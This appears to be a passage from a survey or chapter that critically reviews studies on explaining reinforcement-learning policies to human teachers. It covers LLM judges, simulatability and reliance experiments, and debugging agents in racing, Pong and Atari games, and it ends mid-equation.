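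In one sample question, an agent stands at (1, 3) on a 5 × 5 grid, with the exit at (4, 4) and a trap at (2, 3). The language model has to order the moves up, down, left and right from best to worst. Suppose that the coordinates are row and column, that the agent never slips, and that the trap ends the run:

| Move | Leads to | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 4) | 1 |
| Up | (0, 3) | 1 |
| Left | (1, 2) | 1 |
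| Down | The trap | 0 |

Gross and Spieker give the reply "right, down, up, left" to show the required format. It would be wrong under these assumptions because it ranks the step into the trap second. "Left, up, right, down" would be correct, since moves of equal value may come in any order. Moving left leads away from the exit, but a detour doesn't reduce the chance of eventually reaching it. This reference therefore could not be used to confirm an explanation that the move wastes time.

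Other questions ask for the probability of success, the worst action, the safer of two states, or whether a group of states contains a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached. Gross and Spieker asked three language models such questions in seven small tasks. On average, Qwen3.5 scored 0.85, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70 and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, while random answers scored 0.51.

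Random answers scored surprisingly high. In most tasks, they scored about half on the question about the probability of success. That would be nearly impossible if only exact matches counted, so the scoring probably gives credit for near misses. In several tasks, random answers scored exactly 0 or 1 on choosing the safer of two states. This suggests that those scores come from very few questions, although they count as much towards the average as any other score.

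The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river and 0.98 on a water-measuring puzzle, but only 0.59 on a scheduling task, where random answers scored 0.53. Both puzzles are famous, so Qwen3.5 may be repeating solutions from its training data. They also involve no chance, which makes them easier to work out. Testing it on disguised versions of the puzzles would help separate the two explanations.

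Gross and Spieker tried to select the hardest questions, but this made only a small difference. Compared with random selection, it lowered the score in 75 comparisons, raised it in 61 and left it unchanged in 84. One reason may be that their measure gives rankings with ties the highest difficulty, although a tie makes a ranking easier because any order of the tied moves is correct. The difficulty of a ranking is 1 minus the smallest gap between neighbouring values, so the grid question above, with three tied moves, gets the maximum of 1.

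The more serious limitation is that the test doesn't involve the policy being explained. It measures a language model's knowledge of the task and of optimal behaviour in it. Gross and Spieker call this knowledge a necessary condition, since a model that can't distinguish a safe state from a dead end cannot write faithful explanations that depend on the difference. This is true of an explanation such as "The agent moved left to avoid the trap", but a language model can report that a decision path tested for a corner and a speed without identifying the best action. Knowledge of good behaviour can even cause errors, as it seems to have done when GPT-4 mistook searchers for rescuers.

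Gross and Spieker point out that the same approach would work for a fixed policy. The model checker would calculate how likely that policy is to reach the goal, and the question to the language model would change accordingly. This would catch a text that describes a reckless policy as safe, but it wouldn't test the stated reason for an action. It also requires a complete model of the task with a finite number of states, so it wouldn't work for a race car with continuous physics. If the policy is readable, a builder can check reasons more easily by comparing the text with the policy's decision path or calculation.

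### Language models as judges

Checking thousands of explanations by hand is slow, so researchers often let another language model grade them. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) studied language models both as writers and as judges of explanations. The writing models explained the actions of neural networks that played Lunar Lander or balanced a pole on a cart. For each action, the writing models received the state, the rules of the task, a list of common mistakes, and a score for how much each observed variable had contributed to the network's choice.

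Human experts gave each explanation two marks, each from 0 to 2. The first, soundness, measures whether the explanation is right about the action's effect and how the action serves the goal. The second, which Belouadah and colleagues call fidelity, measures whether the explanation mentions the variables that contributed most, not how well a surrogate copies a policy. An unsound explanation gets 0 for both.

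The table gives the average soundness scores in Lunar Lander, based on 15 states and three runs. For the second column, the model criticized and revised its explanation several times and kept the version it rated highest. For the third, Belouadah and colleagues trained the model on 500 explanations per task, which o1-preview had written and people had checked.

| Writer | One attempt | With revisions | After training |
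|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Revising helped GPT-4o more than the small Llama model, which was bad at judging its own drafts. When DeepSeek-R1 criticized and rated the drafts instead, the small model's average rose to 2.00. A developer limited to a small model could train it or pair it with a stronger one.

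An explanation can get a high mark for soundness even if it isn't based on the policy. In the example that gets full marks, the explanation is that the agent fires the left engine to reduce its tilt and land safely. Anyone who knows the game could write that without having seen the network. Only the second mark depends on the policy, and it relies on contribution scores that approximate what the network does.

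To test the judges, Belouadah and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mark 198 Lunar Lander explanations and took the majority verdict. The judges matched the experts' mark for soundness in 76% of cases. That is only slightly more than the 75% that a judge who always gave full marks would have matched, because the experts gave full marks to 148 of the explanations. Weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for the second mark. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 0.77.

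The judges recognized 125 of the 148 sound explanations. Of the 38 unsound ones, they marked about 25 as unsound and gave full marks to about seven. They did worst on the 12 explanations the experts considered partly right, agreeing with the experts on only one. Sometimes they mistook a harmless difference in wording for a contradiction, such as "assists" versus "increases" rightward movement. This error largely disappeared when the judge and the writer came from the same company. In other cases, one precise and correct statement led the judges to overlook vague ones next to it.

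Belouadah and colleagues then inserted typical mistakes into correct explanations, raising the number of unsound explanations from 38 to 95. The judges caught 76 of these, or 80%, and the paper attributes the improvement to a more balanced set. But the balance of the set should not affect judges who mark each explanation separately. If their verdicts on the original 38 stayed the same, they caught about 51 of the 57 inserted mistakes, or 89%, compared with 66% of the natural ones. The inserted mistakes were probably easier to spot, so a builder who tests a judge only on inserted mistakes will overestimate how well it catches natural ones.

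Such a judge can still be useful for a first pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations are unsound, and the builder rereads everything that gets less than full marks. At the rates for natural mistakes, the builder would reread about 222 explanations, 82 of them unsound, and miss the other 18 unsound ones among the 778 with full marks.

The judges behind these figures were given the task rules and the contribution scores. Other studies also gave their judges something to compare with. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues, for example, had GPT-5 grade correctness against a human-written explanation. One of the researchers reviewed all the verdicts and found them mostly reliable, although GPT-5 overrated very short answers on conciseness.

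Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of the true facts and had it rank three explanations of the same action, one from each type of prompt. The explanation based on the decision path usually came first. In Pacman, however, GPT-4o ranked GPT-4's explanations based on the current observation alone as the most correct in 40% of cases, and those based on the decision path in 32%. A ranking also can't show whether the top explanation is correct, because all three may be wrong.

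For a policy with named parts, the builder can give the language model that acts as judge a narrower task. The model only lists the variables, thresholds and purposes that the text mentions, and an ordinary program compares the list with the decision path. The builder then does not have to rely on the model's opinion of whether a sentence sounds right. In the example of the car that accelerates into a corner, the list would contain "leaving the corner", and the program would find no such variable in the tree.

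## Measuring whether people can predict the policy

An accurate explanation of a policy can still leave readers with the wrong idea of what the policy will do. They may misread a threshold, or fill a gap in the text with their own knowledge of driving. A simulatability study measures how often this happens. Readers see a situation and predict the policy's action, and the builder counts the correct predictions. A teacher who can predict the policy can look for faults in situations the car has not reached yet.

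### Setting up the study

Readers can often predict a policy by common sense, without understanding the explanation. For example, the summary of the constant-speed controller ends with "It responds only to speed." People who have never seen this summary may well guess that a car doing 40 on an empty road will speed up, so a question about an empty road is a poor test of understanding. If there is a hairpin bend ahead, they will guess that the car brakes, and only someone who has understood the summary will predict that it accelerates. The study needs plenty of questions like this second one.

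*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) disguised the task to keep participants from relying on common sense. One of the robots was a taxi that avoided mud and gained reward at recharging stations. Participants saw these as yellow squares and green hexagons, so they had to learn from the robot's behaviour which shape it avoided.

The explanation must not give away the answer. A question about whether the policy brakes at a corner, for example, can't include the explanation "The policy brakes because there is a corner ahead." Zhang and colleagues explained an agent's current move and asked people to predict its next one. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a stricter test, in which people read explanations for one set of video clips and then made predictions for new clips without explanations. This is closer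 to what a teacher has to do when she plans her next demonstration.

At least one group should go through the same procedure without an explanation. In the study by Tambwekar and colleagues, readers predicted a simulated car's actions in four short clips, then predicted them again for the same clips with an explanation. Seeing a clip again probably helps by itself, and no group saw the clips again without an explanation. We can therefore use the study to compare forms of explanation, but not to measure how much any of them helped. I would also add a group that reads an equally long text about a different policy. If this group predicts just as well, the readers of the real explanation were probably not using its content.

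A simple count of correct answers treats a lucky guess like a confident prediction. Tambwekar and colleagues also asked how sure the readers were and calculated

$$\text{score} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{2n}\,\delta_{2n} - \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{1n}\,\delta_{1n}$$

Here c is the reader's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and δ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The first index is 1 before the explanation and 2 after it. Suppose a reader starts with two correct and two wrong predictions, all with a confidence of 0.6, which sum to 0. After the explanation she makes three correct predictions at 0.8 and a wrong one at 1, which gives 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. If she had given the wrong one a confidence of 0.2, she would have scored 2.2. More confident readers get more extreme scores than cautious ones with the same answers, so the builder should also report the number of correct predictions.

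Few readers who predict a whole path will get every step right, so Narayan also measured regret, the difference in total reward between the reader's path and the robot's. One unnecessary move then counts as a much smaller mistake than crossing several patches of mud.

A study needs about 90 independent answers per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% correct. Four answers from one person are not independent, since someone who has misunderstood the policy will probably get several of them wrong. It is safer to calculate a score for each person and compare the scores.

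### Preference is a poor guide

Readers' judgments of which explanation is most helpful can differ sharply from how well they predict the policy, though these judgments are much easier to collect.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, 29 participants, mostly students, watched a search-and-rescue agent without knowing its strategy. They predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. A language model wrote some of the explanations from the decision path and others from raw states and actions. A human expert wrote some too, and the rest came from a template that put the decision path into words.

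People predicted significantly better with the language model's text about the decision path than with the raw-state text, the template or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4, 14 and 18 times as high, but the paper's appendix and main text differ on which comparison each number belongs to. The appendix has 14 for no explanation, 18 for the raw-state text and 4 for the template, while the main text has 4, 14 and 18 for the same three comparisons, respectively. If half of the predictions were right without an explanation, odds 4 times as high would mean 80% right and odds 14 times as high would mean 93%, so the benefit is large in either version. In both versions, the raw-state text also looks no better than no explanation, and possibly worse.

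Yet when people compared two explanations side by side, they did not significantly prefer the decision-path text to the raw-state text. In interviews, some admitted that the raw-state text did not fit the agent's strategy, but they liked it as much or more because it could have been true of some other agent. A teacher needs an explanation that is true of the agent she is teaching, because she has to correct that agent.

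People also preferred the expert's explanations to the language model's, but did not make significantly better predictions with them. This second result is weaker evidence because only 16 pairs of predictions differed. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and significance would have required at least 13 to 3. The expert's explanations could therefore still be noticeably better or worse for prediction.

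The gap may exist partly because people like to have their beliefs confirmed. In pilot tests, Narayan noticed that participants often rated a practice question as more informative when it agreed with what they already thought. Teachers may dislike explanations that contradict them, even though they learn the most from these.

### Trees, programs and text

Tambwekar and colleagues gave each of 231 people one of four descriptions of the same kind of driving policy: a decision tree, a program of if-else statements, a crowd worker's text about the tree, or a simplified version of that text with indented lines. Each person made four predictions about the policy. Readers of the tree got about 1.3 more predictions right on average than readers of the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than readers of the original text. But people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree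 or the program.

The result was reversed for readers with little experience of computer science, a group that includes many human teachers. On a prediction scale from −8 to 8, they scored about 2.2 points higher with the simplified text than with the tree, and about 1.4 points higher than with the program. The recruits from an online work platform who did well with trees may have been used to reading diagrams and code, so a builder should test explanations on people who resemble the actual teachers.

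Tambwekar and colleagues draw a different lesson from the ratings. They argue that people won't use an explanation they can't stand, even if it would let them predict the policy accurately. One reader called the program "functionally useless", and another began to doubt their first guess because of it. This is a good reason to ask about usability too, but usability ratings don't measure understanding.

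### What causal explanations add

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports a 90-person test of causal explanations, which link an action to the agent's goal, in three scenarios built in StarCraft II. Every participant saw one scenario without explanations, one with causal explanations, and one with the paper's own method, which uses the surrogate tree and adds to the explanation the later action that the current one makes possible. Each combination of scenario and explanation condition had 30 participants, who answered four questions each.

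| Scenario | Correct, no explanation | Correct, causal | Correct, with later action | Gave the last kind top marks for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a base | 38% | 53% | 60% | 56% |
| Rescuing a unit | 62% | 71% | 80% | 33% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% | 40% |

(The paper gives the 53% as 50% in one place, but its test statistics fit 53%.)

Causal explanations alone helped little, plausibly because they describe the environment and not the policy. Their only significant advantage over no explanation was in the attack scenario, and its significance depends on how the answers are analyzed. Treating all 120 answers per group as independent gives a p-value of 0.019, while using one score per person gives 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

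The explanations with a later action beat no explanation in all three scenarios, but they beat causal explanations significantly only when people and agent built something together. In that scenario, the study asked participants what they would do next to support the agent, not what the agent would do. An explanation that includes the agent's next step makes this question much easier, which is useful in teamwork but is weaker evidence that readers understood the policy. The method also introduces the later action and the tree together, so the study can't separate their effects.

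In the building scenario, readers also rated the better explanations more highly, but ratings and predictions did not agree across scenarios. Readers were most likely to call these explanations complete in the attack scenario, where they made the most wrong predictions, and least likely in the rescue scenario, where 80% of predictions were right. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have worked on the rescue scenario, although the attack scenario needed more improvement.

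### Text or demonstrations

A teacher can also learn about a policy by watching selected examples of it. Admoni and colleagues compared SySLLM's written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a program that picks important and varied moments from an agent's recordings and joins them into a video. The 192 participants watched two minutes of an agent trying to unlock a door, then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on all eight scales, which covered qualities such as clarity, and 75.5% preferred it overall.

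The second task was more objective. Each participant saw three summaries, all written or all on video, and picked the matching agent for each from three short clips. People did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents. The written summaries did make people more confident in their answers about the short-sighted agent.

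People strongly preferred text, but it did not measurably improve their understanding. The matching task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement. One agent was competent, one could see only a few squares, and one acted at random, and people can tell these apart without being able to predict what any of them will do. Asking people what each agent would do in a new room would have been a harder test.

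One participant said the video showed the agent turning at random corners, and praised the text because "The summary explains why." Those reasons may be what the participant valued most, but they are the least reliable part of the text because they are only guesses based on SySLLM's log.

People who watch demonstrations have to work out the reasons for the behavior themselves, and Narayan tested whether studying mistakes makes this easier. In mathematics lessons, pupils who find and correct errors in worked solutions tend to remember the method better. Narayan's 39 participants watched two robots move through grids, then answered practice questions and received feedback. One group predicted the robot's path, and another predicted it and explained their reasoning. The third group saw a wrong path, often one that many people in an earlier study had drawn, and explained and corrected the error.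 Everyone took a test immediately afterward, and 30 people took another a day or so later.

None of Narayan's six hypotheses was supported. The groups did not differ significantly in correct paths, regret, or how taxing they found the task. Narayan nevertheless writes in the abstract that the findings suggest better retention. On average, the two groups that wrote explanations improved between the tests while the first group got slightly worse, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.590 for correct paths and 0.234 for regret). With only 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, the study could have detected only a very large effect, so whether writing explanations improves retention is still an open question.

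More usefully, participants who wrote mostly about trade-offs, such as whether avoiding the mud is worth a detour, tended to predict better than those who copied earlier examples or restated the goal. This is a correlation in 25 people, and better learners may simply reason this way. But it suggests a simple addition to any study: asking readers why they made each prediction. Their answers can show when they haven't used the explanation, as when someone predicts braking "because I would brake."

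None of Narayan's groups read a text about the robot, and Admoni and colleagues did not test text and video together. For teaching, I would combine a text summary that states the rule with a clip or two of situations in which the rule leads to a surprising action.

### Clear models that did not help

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested some researchers' assumption that people can understand a policy as soon as they can read it. The test covered signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as reaching a flag within a certain number of steps. Siu, Leahy and Mann looked at 25 papers that called such specifications understandable to people, and none had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

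In their own experiment, 62 people judged whether a specification would guarantee that a robot team wins a game of capture the flag. A specification is invalid if no plan can satisfy it, or if even one plan that satisfies it can lose, for example because the specification sends a robot to the flag and back without keeping the robot away from opponents. People saw each specification as a formula, as indented English text, or as a decision tree.

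Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved everything without reading would have got about 50%. The participants approved too readily, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. They did not do significantly better with the English text or the tree than with the formula. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence.

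Tambwekar and colleagues did find large differences between formats, but on a different task. To predict one action from a tree, a reader follows one path. To approve a specification, she has to search in her head for any plan that goes wrong, however clear the layout is. A teacher who decides from a strategy summary that the policy is safe is attempting something like this harder task. She will probably do better with a list of concrete situations and the policy's action in each.

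Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which computer scientists trained in a formal language did not always follow the logic of a specification. When it referred to real-world things, they fell back on everyday reasoning about them. Variable names in a policy, such as "corner ahead", may have the same effect. They make a sentence easy to read, but they can also lead the reader to think about corners and forget what the rule does with them.

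Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found a different problem in experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. All versions of the model made the same predictions, but some displayed their calculation and others hid it, and some used more features than others. People who saw the calculation of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw the calculation were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect that seeing the calculation gave people too much information to deal with.

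That finding is a concern for a teacher, whose job is to notice the policy's errors. It comes from price estimates rather than policies, and her expertise may make her less likely to miss mistakes. But a builder shouldn't assume that a teacher who can predict a bad action will also recognize it as bad, so the study should test both.

### Trust and reliance

Questionnaires about trust have the same weakness as ratings of preference, because an answer can depend on which video the participant happened to see. Tambwekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of the car finishing its drive and others a video of it crashing, both produced by the same policy. People who had seen the car finish had a significantly better attitude towards the system, although their trust ratings did not change significantly.

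It is better to measure reliance, which is what people do with the policy. For each situation, the reader sees the action the policy is about to take, with its explanation, and either accepts it or takes over. The builder decides beforehand which actions are good. Suppose the policy acts well in 80 of 100 situations, and two groups read different texts:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions accepted | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
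| Bad actions accepted | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| All actions accepted | 92 | 74 |
| Difference between the acceptance rates | 95% − 80% = 15 points | 85% − 30% = 55 points |

Readers of text A trust the policy more, but they hardly distinguish between good and bad actions. Readers of text B catch 14 of the 20 bad actions, though they lose some time by interrupting 12 good ones. Text B is clearly better for teaching, because a teacher doesn't correct an action she accepts.

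The builder can also compare how confident readers are when they are right and when they are wrong. In the capture-the-flag experiment, the difference was statistically significant but only 0.09 standard deviations, so participants' confidence was almost useless as a sign of whether they had understood a specification.

Readers may not notice when an explanation is false, either. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark incorrect information in the explanations and found no significant connection between the texts people marked and those that contained invented statements. They conclude that people can't reliably detect these statements. They don't report the share that people missed, and their estimate is very imprecise. It is compatible with the odds of marking a false text being anywhere from a quarter to ten times the odds of marking a true one. The study therefore gives builders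 no reason to rely on people to spot invented statements, though it doesn't prove that people can't.

A teacher's knowledge of driving helps her spot a false statement about the road, but not a false reason such as "to avoid sliding off".

These studies make it likely that a fluent explanation can raise trust in a wrong action, but none of them tests this directly. People approved faulty specifications in all three formats, including raw formulas, so fluency can't be the whole cause. SySLLM's text raised confidence in one comparison, but the alternative was a video, not a plainer text. A direct test would show every reader the same bad actions and vary only the explanation. One group would read a fluent reason, another the bare variables and thresholds, and a third would see only the action. If the first group accepts more bad actions than the other two, the fluent wording is harmful, and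 the builder should show the teacher the plainer text.

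## Using explanations to find and correct faults

A teacher who can predict the policy can also start to correct it. Suppose her race car runs wide in sharp corners. She could drive another careful lap and hope for the best, or she could use the explanations to find the part of the policy that is responsible:

1. She reads the summary and writes down what she expects the car to do in a few situations.
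2. She watches the car in those situations.
3. If the car does something wrong, she asks why it took that action and follows the values back to a variable or rule.
4. She changes that part with an instruction, a demonstration or a direct edit.
5. She watches the car again, in the same situations and in new ones.

| Step | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the summary | A missing variable, a misread instruction, a default she never asked for | Anything that training changed afterwards |
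| Watch the car | Bad driving, and actions that contradict the summary | A good action taken for a bad reason |
| Locate the cause | The weight, threshold or variable behind a bad action | A variable that doesn't mean what its name says |
| Change it | A request that the policy has no way to represent | Side effects |
| Retest | A correction that did nothing or broke something else | Faults in situations she doesn't try |

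The third step matters because different faults can look the same from outside. Suppose the car enters a sharp corner at 45 and slides off. A teacher who only watches the car can't tell whether 45 was the policy's target speed or the car failed to slow to a lower target. If the explanation gives the target speed as 45, the target is too high. If it gives 25, the target is fine and the braking is too weak or too late.

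The best correction also depends on the cause of the fault. If the teacher can state the right number, such as a target of 25, a direct edit is best. A demonstration is better for something she can do but can't quantify, such as how gently to turn the wheel. If the policy has no variable for corners, she needs to give an instruction, because training a fixed structure on her laps can't add that variable.

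InterPReT lets users give instructions and demonstrations but not edit the policy directly. One participant typed "Desired speed is 70", which reads like an edit, but training may have changed the 70 as it would any other weight.

### InterPReT's user study

Zhu and colleagues tested InterPReT with 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience developing AI. Half taught a simulated race car using both instructions and demonstrations, and could read the strategy summary. The other half could only give demonstrations, which trained a conventional neural network, and could not request a summary.

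Everyone first practised driving until they completed three good laps in a row or made 20 attempts. They then taught and tested the car on a single track. They could start it at any position, angle and speed, and train as many policies as they liked, but they had to test their car at least four times before stopping. They could earn a bonus of up to $5, depending on how fast their final car was.

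The researchers then ran each final car under four conditions and measured its average speed as the amount of track covered per unit of time. The averages on the training track were 51.5 with InterPReT and 49.6 without. The interval in the first row below is calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Test | Advantage of InterPReT | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training track, normal start | 1.9 | −6.3 to 10.1 | 0.641 |
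| Ten new tracks, 47 starts on each | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 | 0.034 |
| Training track, 46 unusual starts | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 | 0.040 |
| Training track, random noise added to the actions | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 | 0.042 |

InterPReT's cars were clearly faster in the three harder tests. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the two groups were equivalent on the training track, but their test counted any difference of less than 9 as equivalent, which would include the advantage of 8.1 on new tracks. The study therefore shows that InterPReT helps in unfamiliar conditions, but it can't show that the benefit is larger there than on the training track.

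The study also left out one person whose car averaged 7.3, slower than a car that only steers left. The paper doesn't report which group this person was in. If it was the InterPReT group, including the result would lower that group's average on the training track from 51.5 to 49.0, just below the other group's.

The paper reports that participants gave 5,455 demonstrations on average with InterPReT and 9,699 without it (p = 0.020). These numbers are almost certainly counts of time steps, since the average session lasted about half an hour, too short for thousands of separate demonstrations. The simulator runs 25 time steps a second. If so, participants drove for about 3.6 minutes with InterPReT and 6.5 minutes without it, or 44% less with InterPReT.

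Needing less data did not save the teachers any time. Sessions with InterPReT lasted 36 minutes on average, compared with 28 minutes for the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few participants, InterPReT sessions could be anywhere from 2 minutes shorter to 17 minutes longer on average. Thinking of instructions, waiting for the language model and reading summaries may have taken up the time that participants saved on driving.

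Participants also rated the system on a standard usability questionnaire, averaging 27.8 in both groups. Zhu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0235 as confirmation that InterPReT is no less usable. But their test statistic of 0.059 would normally give a p-value of about 0.48, and they don't state a margin that could explain the difference. The averages are better evidence than the test, because they make a drop of more than about two points unlikely.

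With each new policy that a participant trained using InterPReT, the car's average speed on the training track rose by about 1.2 (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0). Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that interaction is important, and suggest that feedback from the agent helped people choose their next demonstration or instruction. They may be right, but later policies were also trained on more demonstrations, and the participants had practised driving more by then. The analysis covers only the InterPReT group, so we don't know whether the neural networks improved just as quickly.

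### What the summary contributed

The best evidence that the summary helped is that one participant took the word "border" from it and asked for maximum speed whenever the border value was below 0.4. This example covers steps one and four of the procedure.

But the published account omits the fifth step and doesn't report how the car drove afterwards. Suppose the old target speed fell evenly from 85 to 25 as the border value rose from 0 to 1, and that the maximum speed is 100. At 0.41, the target is still about 60, but at 0.39 it is now 100. A car approaching a corner has to slow by 40 as soon as the value crosses the threshold, and may not do so in time. The participant could test this by starting the car at full speed just before a moderately sharp corner.

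Zhu and colleagues write that some participants deliberately used variable names from the summary, but they don't report how many did so or how often people opened the summary. The study can't show that the summary contributed to the advantage in the table above, because the two groups also differed in their instructions and in the structured policy.

The later comparisons with cars trained without the instructions, or without the structure, don't isolate the effect of the summary either. Some participants read a summary before writing their instructions, so any effect it had is part of the effect of the instructions.

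A direct test would give one group the full system and another group the same system without the summary button. If the summary accounts for half of the advantage of 8.1 on new tracks, and the cars vary as much as the ones in this study, the test would need about 85 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the summary's effect.

The participants' expectations give little evidence that the summary taught them much about their cars' strengths. Those who had used InterPReT rated their car's performance on the training track significantly higher than the other group did. Their cars were also faster on new tracks, but the average ratings for those tracks, 4.5 and 3.9, did not differ significantly (p = 0.344). Zhu and colleagues conclude that people could not identify what allowed their policies to cope with new tracks, but the sample is too small to be sure. Comparing each person's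 rating with the speed of their own car would be more informative than comparing group averages, because a teacher needs to know about her own car.

### The wrong object in Pong

SCoBots provide a clearer example of finding and correcting a fault by reading a policy. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree for Pong and found that it relied on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This shortcut works because the opponent follows the ball.

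To check their reading, they hid the opponent while it continued to play. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. They corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the objects the policy can use, and the retrained agent could play both versions:

| Version of the game | Before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Pong with a hidden opponent | No better than random play | Can play |

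The scores with a hidden opponent appear only in a chart, without exact figures. For comparison, random play scores −20.7 in ordinary Pong, and the best possible score is 21.

The score in ordinary Pong hardly changed, so nobody could have found the fault or confirmed the correction from it. The researchers used the explanation to choose which altered game to try. In principle, they could have hidden each of the three moving objects in turn without reading the tree, but this would not be feasible with fifty.

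The corrected agent had also lost other inputs, such as the colours of objects, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing the opponent. This hardly matters for the hidden-opponent result, because hiding the opponent can't affect an agent that never sees it. The correction could make the agent play worse, since it can't aim away from an opponent it can't see, but the scores show no sign of this.

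A builder can now run this kind of retest without programming the altered games. *JAXtari* (2026), a collection of arcade games made for easy modification, includes versions of Pong in which the opponent moves at random or stands still after returning a shot. Both changes break the link between the opponent and the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues also corrected agents by adding rewards. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tended to stay there and a high score would have been misleading. A reward for moving towards the young kangaroo got the agent to finish the level.

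Their first correction for Skiing introduced a new fault. The skier has to pass between pairs of flags, so they rewarded the agent for getting close to the flags. It learned to stop between two flags and stay there. They then added a reward for speed, and the average score rose to −6,530, compared with −23,004 for the agent without any guidance and −4,336 for a human player. Both rewards seem sensible when you read them, and they had to watch the skier to find out that the first one was not enough.

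Guidance can also make an agent worse. In Boxing, the average score fell from 97.1 without guidance to 69.0 with it. The researchers had removed the inputs they considered unimportant, including the fighters' velocities and previous positions. This probably left the agent unable to tell which way its opponent was moving. The inputs were easy to understand and the person who removed them understood the game, but neither guaranteed a good correction.

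### Explanations and corrections in other machine learning

Researchers have studied this exchange for longer with classifiers, which sort items into categories, than with policies. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes explanatory debugging, in which the system explains each prediction to the user and the user explains any correction back. The prototype, EluciDebug, sorts texts using keywords that people can add, remove or reweight.

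Participants understood the system 52% better than people who used a traditional learning system, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This is encouraging for teachers of structured policies, who also have named parts to adjust. But the twofold gain is the best case, and the system combines explanations with a new way to make corrections, so the result, as with InterPReT, reflects both together. Editing a keyword may well be faster than labelling many texts, even without a good explanation.

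Explanations can also influence the person looking for faults. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked 36 people to teach a model to predict whether someone earns more than $80,000 a year. The model selected the cases where its predictions were least certain, and participants labelled them. One group saw only the person's details, another also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw both, plus a bar chart of the five details that most influenced the prediction.

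The models learned equally well in all three groups. With 20 answers, a new model's accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points when people saw only the details, 11.7 when they also saw the prediction, and 11.8 when they saw the chart as well. But adding the chart to the prediction helped people who had done well in a practice round give better answers, and led those who had done badly to give worse ones. The people who had done badly more often agreed with the model when it was wrong.

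Each group had only 12 people. The researchers also tested many combinations of factors and dropped those that were not significant, so the remaining p-values of 0.03 and 0.05 overstate the evidence. The result is still plausible, because a person who doesn't know the answer may take a chart of reasons as a sign that the model's answer is correct.

A human teacher usually knows the task well, so she may resemble the first kind of participant. But people who can drive a real car may know little about a simulated one, and some participants in the InterPReT study could not reliably finish a lap. A simple precaution is to ask the teacher what the car should do before she sees what it did and why. The explanation then can't influence her answer, and any later change of mind is visible.

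The charts did improve people's comments. People who saw only predictions mostly commented on the person's job. Those who saw the chart commented on a wider range of details, and their most common request, in 81 comments, was to change a weight, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". In another 28 comments, they asked to remove a detail, add one, or reverse the effect of one. A teacher could make these changes directly to a structured policy. However, 45% of all comments on the explanations had too little content to be useful, such as "I agree".

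Some participants asked for the same change repeatedly. Ghai and colleagues infer that these participants had a particular range in mind for the weight. Another likely reason is that their requests had no effect, because the model learned only from people's answers and not from their comments. A system that invites corrections should either apply them or tell the teacher that it can't.

Six comments expressed confusion about how the model combined its reasons. In one case, every detail pointed to a high income, but the model predicted a low one because it started from a large negative constant. The participant missed this constant even though the chart showed it as a separate bar. Policies have constants too, so if a car steers slightly left even when every input is zero, the explanation should mention this in words.

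People rated explanations lower when the model's prediction was wrong, so a builder could use low ratings to decide which actions to examine first. Explanations also made people trust the untrained model less and the trained one more, which should help a teacher decide when to stop teaching.

### Explanations that also train the agent

In all these examples, the agent learns from the teacher's response to an explanation. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) lets the agent learn from the explanation itself, in Connect 4 and Lunar Lander.

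They first label examples of moves with the concepts that apply to them, such as reducing the spacecraft's tilt, and turn these into sentences with a template. They then train a model that places each move and each sentence at a point in the same space. For a move at distance d from a sentence, the training error is

$$(d - y)^2$$

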